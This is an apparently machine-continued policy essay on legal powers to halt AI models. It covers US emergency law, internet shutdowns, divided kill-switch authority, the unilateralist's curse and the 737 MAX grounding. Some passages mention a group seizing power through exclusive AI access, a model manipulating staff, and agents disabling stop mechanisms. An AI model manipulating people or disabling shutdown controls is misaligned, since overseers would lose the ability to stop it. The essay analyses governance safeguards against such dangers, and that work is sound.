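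In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248 to 181 vote to override him fell short of the required two-thirds. Congress has ended only one emergency by law, the one for COVID-19 in April 2023, and President Biden had already planned to let that expire a month later. For most of the National Emergencies Act's history, Congress ignored the reviews the law requires every six months. In March 2025 the House majority voted that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days, which suspended the deadline for a vote on the emergency behind tariffs on Canada and Mexico.

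More than 40 US national emergencies are in force, and presidents have renewed the oldest every year since the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. The annual renewal has become a formality. The age of these emergencies is not proof of abuse, though, because most are the legal basis for sanctions that Congress broadly supports.

The export regulations that Lutnick used against Anthropic once depended on emergency powers for 17 years. The statute behind them expired in August 2001, and President George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep them in force. He and his successors renewed this stopgap every year until Congress passed a new statute in 2018, by which time nobody treated the situation as a crisis.

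### Emergency powers in other countries

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored national constitutions on how easily a government can declare an emergency and what it may do afterwards, such as rule by decree, censor the press or suspend other rights. To test whether strong emergency powers help, *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022) compared those scores with deaths from natural disasters, adjusting for each disaster's severity.

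Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, even though such powers are meant to save lives. Basic human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. They had not expected the result on deaths, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

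That explanation is plausible but unproven. Countries that give their leaders sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals or weaker buildings, and no study of this kind can fully account for these differences. The result on rights is easier to believe, because many of these powers are meant to suspend rights.

In a 2020 paper, the two economists also studied emergencies declared after terrorist attacks and found that repression usually increased substantially afterwards. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), they and Mahdi Khesali examined cases in which governments had ignored their own constitutions' emergency rules.

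A power to switch off one AI model is far narrower than a power to rule by decree, so the studies are most relevant to laws that would let an official halt any AI system on broad grounds without anyone else's approval.

### Internet shutdowns

Governments already shut down the internet often enough to show how a power to halt a digital technology gets used. Access Now, a digital rights group that campaigns against such shutdowns, counted 296 deliberate ones in 54 countries in 2024, a record at the time, with more than half in Myanmar and India. The count includes blocks on single platforms as well as complete blackouts.

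| Occasion | Shutdowns in 2024 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 103 | 11 |
| Protests | 74 | 24 |
| School and university exams | 16 | 7 |
| Elections | 12 | 8 |

These are Access Now's descriptions of what was happening at the time. Governments usually say they are protecting public safety or national security, or stopping false information. Sometimes the stated reason is true but trivial. For example, Iraq has repeatedly cut off internet access in most of the country for several hours a day to stop pupils cheating in exams.

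Even a shutdown ordered in good faith may fail. Jan Rydzak found in 2019 that when Indian states cut off the internet during protests, violence tended to increase, perhaps because organisers could no longer keep crowds peaceful. But he could not rule out that officials had cut off access where they already expected trouble.

Internet shutdowns became common because they are easy to order. A ministry calls a few telephone companies, which rarely refuse because they need a licence to operate. Frontier AI is also concentrated in a few companies, so the US government could cut off a large part of the world's users by sending those companies a handful of letters.

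### Switching off a rival's AI

A ruler could abuse a halting power most effectively by using it selectively. Suppose journalists, opposition parties and lawyers rely on AI to search documents, check election returns and prepare cases, while the police use it to watch them. An order that cut off private users but exempted the state would weaken all of these critics at once. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could seize power if it alone controlled sufficiently capable systems. A halting power with exemptions could give a government such exclusive access without its having to build better AI than anyone else's.

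Iran has done something similar with the internet. It blocks major foreign platforms for the public and has cut off connections almost completely during unrest, while officials and favoured journalists have had SIM cards that give them unfiltered access.

The June letters show how easily an American official could draw up such a list. From 26 to 30 June, federal agencies and about 100 approved companies could use Mythos 5, while everyone else had neither model. Nothing suggests that Lutnick chose them for their politics. Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected partners, and it is reasonable to give network defenders a tool first. But Lutnick did not have to publish criteria for the list, so a company he removed could not have shown that it still qualified.

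A ruler who tried to disable AI only for opponents would find it difficult to cut them off completely. They could switch to another developer's model, so the ruler would have to cut off access to several, which would be harder to explain as a response to one fault. Opponents could also run open-weight models on their own machines. Those models are usually less capable than the best commercial ones but may be good enough for searching documents. The danger grows if the gap in capability widens or if a government takes control of the large data centres.

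The law could guard against abuse by making every halt apply to the government as well. An official who also had to give up the model would have less to gain from a false alarm. Security agencies would want an exemption, sometimes for good reasons, since they might need the model to defend against the attack that caused the halt. If the law allowed exemptions, an independent body could at least approve them one by one.

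### Whether a defined power would be safer

People who want Congress to create a halting power reasonably reply that officials can abuse ordinary laws too, and will do so more easily if nobody has defined what they may do. Amodei made a version of this argument days before the June order, when he called for a government power to block dangerous models along with protection against political favouritism.

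In 2026, the US government halted two AI models even though no law gave it a general power to halt AI. This supports the first half of the reply. Refusing to create such a power would not prevent abuse, because officials could still use laws written for other purposes.

The supply-chain cases give some support to the idea that a narrow legal definition can restrain a government. Two courts considered the same company and much the same conduct. The Pentagon lost in California under a law that required an adversary, but won in Washington under one that covered "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The Washington judges said they did not dispute the California ruling, since the statutes differed. A broad definition can make things worse, because officials can then claim that Congress approved what they did. The broader law also entitled companies to notice and a chance to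 respond, but the judges cited urgency and excused the Pentagon's shortcomings.

Emergency law carries a similar risk. The National Emergencies Act requires annual renewals and regular reviews, yet emergencies last for decades because ending one against the president's wishes is so difficult. Bjørnskov and Voigt's results suggest that a clear legal basis does not prevent abuse if the law grants large powers easily. The risk seems to depend on how much the law lets one person do alone and whether anyone else can stop them in time.

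A new power would also leave the old ones in place. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, a Commerce secretary who disliked its conditions could still try to halt a model with an export letter. Congress could say that the new procedure was the only lawful way to halt a deployed model. It did this for wiretapping in 1978, but President Bush's administration began listening to Americans' international calls without warrants in 2001. Such limits do sometimes work. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, and several justices relied on the fact that Congress had provided other procedures and declined to authorise seizures.

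Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, suggests a better procedure, in which the government would disclose a jailbreak to the developer in confidence and give it a fixed time to repair its safeguards. Officials would escalate only if the repair failed or there was a credible risk of catastrophe. The developer would get written notice and a right of appeal. Before restricting a model, the government would also have to show that the same capability was not already available from open-weight or foreign systems.

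Going by Anthropic's evidence, the June order would have failed that last test. But if several models were equally dangerous, each developer could use the test to point to the others, and the government could not halt any of them. To close this loophole, the law would need to let officials act against all of them together.

A common scale for rating jailbreaks would help too. Anthropic has proposed one with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The jailbreak Amazon found would probably score low on the first two and high on the others, since a plain request to fix some code takes no skill. Anthropic would no doubt stress the low scores and the government the high ones, so someone independent would have to score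 jailbreaks and decide how much each measure counts.

A repair period would have been safe in June only if Anthropic, rather than Sacks, was right about the jailbreak, and nobody outside the two organisations could have known which was right on that Friday afternoon. Lutnick ordered the halt, set the terms of the restart and decided when Anthropic had met them. A law could deal with this by allowing an immediate halt that lapses after a few days unless someone other than the official who ordered it has seen the evidence and agreed. Each extension would need stricter approval.

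## Dividing the power to halt, confirm and restart

Several proposals for emergency powers would divide the jobs that Lutnick did alone in June 2026. Someone close to the evidence could start a short halt, others would have to agree to extend it, and someone else would judge whether the system was fit to run again.

The argument for dividing the power is that developers, officials and users all have interests that bias their judgment. Dividing it leaves those biases in place but makes it harder for any one group to keep a dangerous system running or a safe one shut down.

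### Ackerman's escalating majorities

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the law professor Bruce Ackerman worried about governments detaining people without evidence, and he proposed a similar division of emergency powers. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) would let the executive act alone only until the legislature could meet to consider the matter. The state of emergency would then lapse unless legislators kept approving it by larger and larger majorities.

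| Period | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | None |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

Ackerman later wrote in The American Prospect that he was not committed to the exact figures. The important change is who has to win the vote. A US president can now keep a national emergency going with the support of 34 senators, but would eventually need 80 under his rule.

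Ackerman expects this to restrain a president from the start, because a president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the power sparingly. It also lets nervous legislators vote for the emergency just after an attack, when it would pass anyway, and vote against it later without looking weak. A government couldn't get round the rule by letting an emergency lapse and declaring another, because the majority needed for a new one would fall only gradually.

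Requiring rising majorities would also give the executive more reason to hide embarrassing facts. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties the chair and most of the seats on the oversight committees, and give the committees immediate access to every document.

South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. After an initial period of up to 21 days and one extension by simple majority, each further extension needs 60% of the National Assembly. Ackerman notes that a dominant party could reach that threshold alone, since the African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats.

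An AI version would need shorter periods, because two months is a long time for a hospital to go without its software. It would also need approvers who understand the evidence better than most legislators do, perhaps an independent regulator first and a court later. Dangers that don't fade are a harder problem. Ackerman criticises Poland's constitution because it allows an emergency 90 days and a single extension of 60, then ends it whatever is happening. His own plan has a milder form of the same flaw. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous after eight months, yet by then 21 of 100 senators could force it back into service. A better design would replace the emergency order with an ordinary legal process in which the developer had to show that it had fixed the model.

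### A halt that any member of staff can start

Hastings-Woodhouse starts at the bottom of the hierarchy. In her hypothetical government project, any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could have a training run halted immediately:

1. The staff member tells a designated colleague, who carries out the halt. Senior staff take turns in this post, and whoever holds it stays away from the model in case it has learned to manipulate people.
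2. The staff member justifies the halt to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams, perhaps within an hour.
3. If the threat seems credible, the question goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours.
4. The board decides whether to extend the pause. Before training resumes, the technical teams must give the board a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the risk is tolerable.

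Toyota similarly lets any production-line worker who suspects a fault pull a cord to stop the line. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that someone could use a false alarm to sabotage the project, but thinks that requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit the damage.

Her plan concerns training, where an hour's pause only wastes some computing time. Shutting off a popular commercial model for an hour could disrupt thousands of businesses, so a junior engineer at a developer should probably be able to throttle a deployed model, or move its users to an earlier version, but not cut everyone off.

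The plan also requires approval from senior people for a longer pause, and a case from the technical teams for resuming. Rules for deployed systems would have to specify what happens if neither group acts.

### Perez's plan for many switches

Perez is more concerned with whether anyone could carry out an order to halt. He would require each company that controls part of an AI agent's operation to maintain a way to stop that part, and to use it when ordered.

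He would also let the agency that oversees the system give emergency orders to the system's infrastructure providers, the companies that supply computing power, host models or carry an agent's requests to its tools. An order would have to be necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. It would have to identify the activity to stop, give reasons and limit the disruption to other users. It would also have to state the conditions for restarting and who could certify that the company had met them. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and the companies affected could get a prompt review.

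This distributes the switches but not the decision to use them. Perez reasonably thinks that dividing authority among several agencies makes coordination harder. The companies would instead agree before deployment on a shutdown plan that binds them all. But a separate body should confirm each renewal, or the expiry date could become a formality, as it has for American national emergencies.

More stop switches also give impostors more targets. Perez wants companies to authenticate every stop command with equipment that runs separately from the agent, so the agent could neither decide whether to obey nor disable the mechanism.

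### Five holders and one decision

The number of people who must agree should depend on how often they are wrong. Suppose five holders examine a system independently, and each judges 5% of safe systems and 70% of dangerous ones to be dangerous.

Suppose five people can each vote to halt a system, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging a safe system as unsafe. If any one of them can order a halt, they will wrongly halt a safe system about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). In most of those cases only one person is mistaken, so requiring two to agree cuts wrongful halts to 2.3%.

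| Holders who must agree | Safe systems halted | Dangerous systems halted |
|---|---|---|
| One | 23% | 99.8% |
| Two | 2.3% | 97% |
| Three | 0.1% | 84% |
| Four | 0.003% | 53% |
| Five | Almost none | 17% |

One holder acting alone would halt 5% of safe systems and 70% of dangerous ones. Requiring two or three of five holders to agree would halt fewer safe systems and more dangerous ones.

The choice between one, two and three depends on what a halt costs. Take the 10,000 systems from the earlier example of false alarms, of which 100 are dangerous and would each do $1 billion of damage. The net savings, in billions of dollars, would be:

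| Cost of each halt | One holder can halt | Two must agree | Three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 97.4 | 96.6 | 83.6 |
| $50 million | −17 | 81 | 79 |
| $200 million | −368 | 33 | 65 |

One holder is enough to order a halt that causes very little disruption, but three must agree to a more disruptive one. This supports letting one person order a brief or partial halt and requiring more people to agree as it gets longer. Ackerman and Hastings-Woodhouse reach roughly the same conclusion by different arguments. The calculation assumes that a halt prevents all the damage and that every holder who sees danger acts on it. The volunteer's dilemma gives some reason to doubt the second assumption.

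### The unilateralist's curse

The 23% figure illustrates a problem described in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Several people can each take an action that affects everyone. All want what is best for the group, but each has to estimate whether the action would do more good than harm. Even if the action would be harmful on balance, it happens whenever one person is optimistic enough to go ahead.

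If each of N people has a probability p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the paper's main model, each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of one. If the true value is −1, one person would go ahead about 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one does is about 50%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the outcome depends on the most extreme estimate rather than the average, which tends to be accurate when there are many estimates.

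Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because the most reluctant person then decides. In a Norse myth cited by Bostrom and colleagues, the god Baldr could leave the underworld if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. Similarly, five holders who had to agree unanimously would halt only 17% of dangerous systems.

Sharing evidence before acting may settle the disagreement. If there isn't time, a holder can ask whether a halt would still seem justified if the other four had all looked at the system and disagreed. In one version of the model, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimate is above zero, but each of four people should wait for an estimate at least one standard deviation above zero.

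Another remedy is to name one decision-maker. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas show that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, though everyone would then depend on that person's judgment. They prefer that people follow existing laws and institutions where these prevent anyone from acting alone.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't clearly support deferring to the group, as the 2016 paper concedes. The person who breaks ranks is sometimes the only one who is right, and silencing that person would be harmful if an AI system really was dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues say that the curse is milder when people can undo the action. A one-hour halt is easier to undo than a permanent withdrawal, so it makes sense to accept some mistaken short halts. But they warn of a tug-of-war between people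 who disagree, so the rules should prevent one holder from restarting a system while the others are still examining it.

### Shared evidence and shared pressure

The figures for five holders apply only if the holders decide independently. If all five rely on the same test report from the developer and always reach the same conclusion, they will halt 5% of safe systems and 70% of dangerous ones, no matter how many of them must agree. A single holder would do the same.

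Partial dependence has much of the same effect. If the five holders follow the same report half the time and judge separately the other half, requiring three to agree results in wrongful halts in 2.6% of safe cases, more than 20 times the rate for independent holders.

Pressure can also push all the holders in the same direction. If lobbying reduced each holder's chance of acting on a real danger from 70% to 40%, three of the five would agree to halt only 32% of dangerous systems, down from 84%. Five agency heads whom the same president can dismiss are vulnerable to such pressure. A court, a foreign regulator and an evaluator with its own access to the model would be a better group, even if smaller.

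Sharing evidence helps to correct individual mistakes but can also spread one mistake to everybody, which is another reason for each holder to record a judgment before hearing the others.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have divided this power for decades, because each country decides which aircraft may use its airspace. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX tested the arrangement. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 (Channels TV, *Key dates in the Boeing 737 MAX crisis*, 2019). In both crashes, an automated system that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

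No regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash, though any of them could have. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated in December 2018 that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if left unfixed, but let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. Axios' *Everything you need to know about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes* (2019) reports that American pilots had also filed at least five complaints about trouble controlling the aircraft. Other regulators depended heavily on the FAA and Boeing for evidence, so giving many regulators the power to ground the aircraft helped little.

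After the second crash, regulators moved within three days:

- **11 March:** China became the first country to ban the aircraft.
- **12 March:** The European Union's regulator suspended flights as a precaution, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *EASA Suspends 737 MAX Operations* (2019). The FAA still said the aircraft was safe, and Boeing's chief executive defended it in a call with President Trump, Fortune (2019) reported.
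- **13 March:** The United States grounded it. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) points out that this was one day after the FAA had said it had no basis for doing so.

The FAA cited new evidence from the wreckage that made the two crashes look alike. By then at least 42 other countries had acted, and Boeing was recommending a worldwide suspension, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*. The evidence and the pressure arrived together, so it is impossible to say how much each influenced the FAA.

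Letting each country halt flights separately did make the halt faster. China didn't need American consent, and if it had been wrong, its ban would have stopped flights only in China. But the 42 bans weren't independent findings, because many countries acted on the same two crashes and on each other's example, with little technical data. This was a reasonable precaution, but if the aircraft had been sound, they could all have made the same mistake.

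The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, after 20 months. Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, its airline had to install software that compared two sensors, separate some wiring, test the sensors and complete a test flight. Pilots needed new simulator training. The FAA also inspected newly built aircraft itself instead of delegating the final approval to Boeing.

Europe's regulator did its own review and test flights, and didn't clear the plane to fly again until January 2021. It also required a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning that had distracted the crews, so its review improved the repair as well as checking it. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights until January 2023, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of that delay was due to caution and how much to bad relations with the United States.

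Even good restart conditions cover only known faults. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because of a manufacturing error unrelated to the earlier crashes. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day.

### Conditions for restarting an AI system

Boeing had a list of repairs that other people could check. An AI developer often can't trace bad behaviour to a part and replace it, so the restart condition would have to be based on the system's behaviour. The developer could reproduce the original failure, show that the repair prevents both that failure and similar ones, and let an independent evaluator try to trigger it again. The developer could then restore the system to a few users before everyone else.

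Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came back in roughly this way, though no law required it and one official set all the terms. A halting order should therefore list its restart conditions as soon as the fault is understood, and those conditions should cover only the danger that justified the halt. An evaluator who finds a new danger could ask for a new order. Someone other than the official who ordered the halt should certify that the conditions have been met.

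The certifier also needs a deadline, or a company could lose its product to a slow review. If the certifier misses the deadline, a system halted for a modest fault could return with restrictions, but one halted because it might cause a catastrophe should stay off, and the certifier should have to explain the delay to a court. California's proposal would end an order once the imminent danger had passed, and it would be safer with a requirement of this kind.

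### Keeping services running during a halt

A halt is easier to order if the services that depend on the system can manage without it. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or keeping the water running. Existing continuity rules require plans for emergencies and recovery, but he found none that requires the capacity to deliver the service without AI. He also wants the regulator to have a fallback, in case it depends on a system it may have to halt.

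The simplest fallback is an earlier or weaker model, but it may have the same fault, since a trick that gets past one model's safeguards may well work on its predecessor. After several years of progress, the last model that everyone trusts may also be too weak for the work. Critical services might do better with a narrow program built for one task, or with people who still know how to do the job.

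Those people need practice. When a ransomware attack made Ireland's health service shut down its computer systems in May 2021, hospitals went back to pen and paper. They kept treating emergencies but cancelled many appointments, and full recovery took about four months. American hospitals have to test their emergency generators every month, and a similar drill with the AI switched off would show whether the written plan worked. Drills and spare computing power for a substitute model would both cost money, and a clinic that uses AI only to draft letters shouldn't have to pay for either.

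A fallback also changes how many holders need to agree to a halt. If it cut the cost of a halt from $200 million to $50 million in the five-holder example, the best rule would require two holders to agree instead of three, and the group would catch 97% of dangerous systems instead of 84%.

No fallback can undo what an agent has already done. Perez therefore suggests a delay before some actions become final, so that a bank can hold an agent's large transfer or a company can recover files an agent has deleted. The delay should apply only where the possible harm justifies it, since a late payment can do damage too. He also wants institutions to keep copies of essential records where the agent can't reach them.

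### Delay, blame and vetoes

Dividing the power to halt can slow the response. If two holders had to agree before anyone could stop an agent that was attacking a network, the attack might be over before they agreed. Letting one holder start a short halt mostly solves this problem. But when a danger takes weeks to understand, the short halt may expire while the evidence is still unclear. For those cases, the confirming body would need to be able to impose a partial restriction, with a date for a final decision.

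Dividing these powers can also blur responsibility. After a missed halt, the developer could blame the regulator for not confirming the danger, and the regulator could blame the evaluator for a weak report. The law should therefore name one person for each decision and keep a record of what that person knew. Even then, the person who starts a halt may be less careful because someone else will check the decision, and the second person may assume that the first has already checked the evidence. Both would need to examine the evidence themselves, which takes longer.

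Each extra approval required for a halt also gives a company another chance to block it. If five holders share the power to halt a system, the company needs to persuade only one of them to refuse under a unanimity rule, but three if any three can order a halt. Unanimity is therefore a bad rule for starting or confirming a halt. It is more defensible for restarting a system that could cause a catastrophe, but one stubborn or politically motivated holder could keep a repaired system off for years. A court should be able to overrule a refusal that has no evidence behind it.

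Staffing is the practical difficulty, because five bodies would compete for the same small group of experts. They would probably hire the same contractors to run the same tests, and so make the same mistakes. Two well-staffed bodies with separate access to the evidence would be safer than five that all rely on the developer for it.
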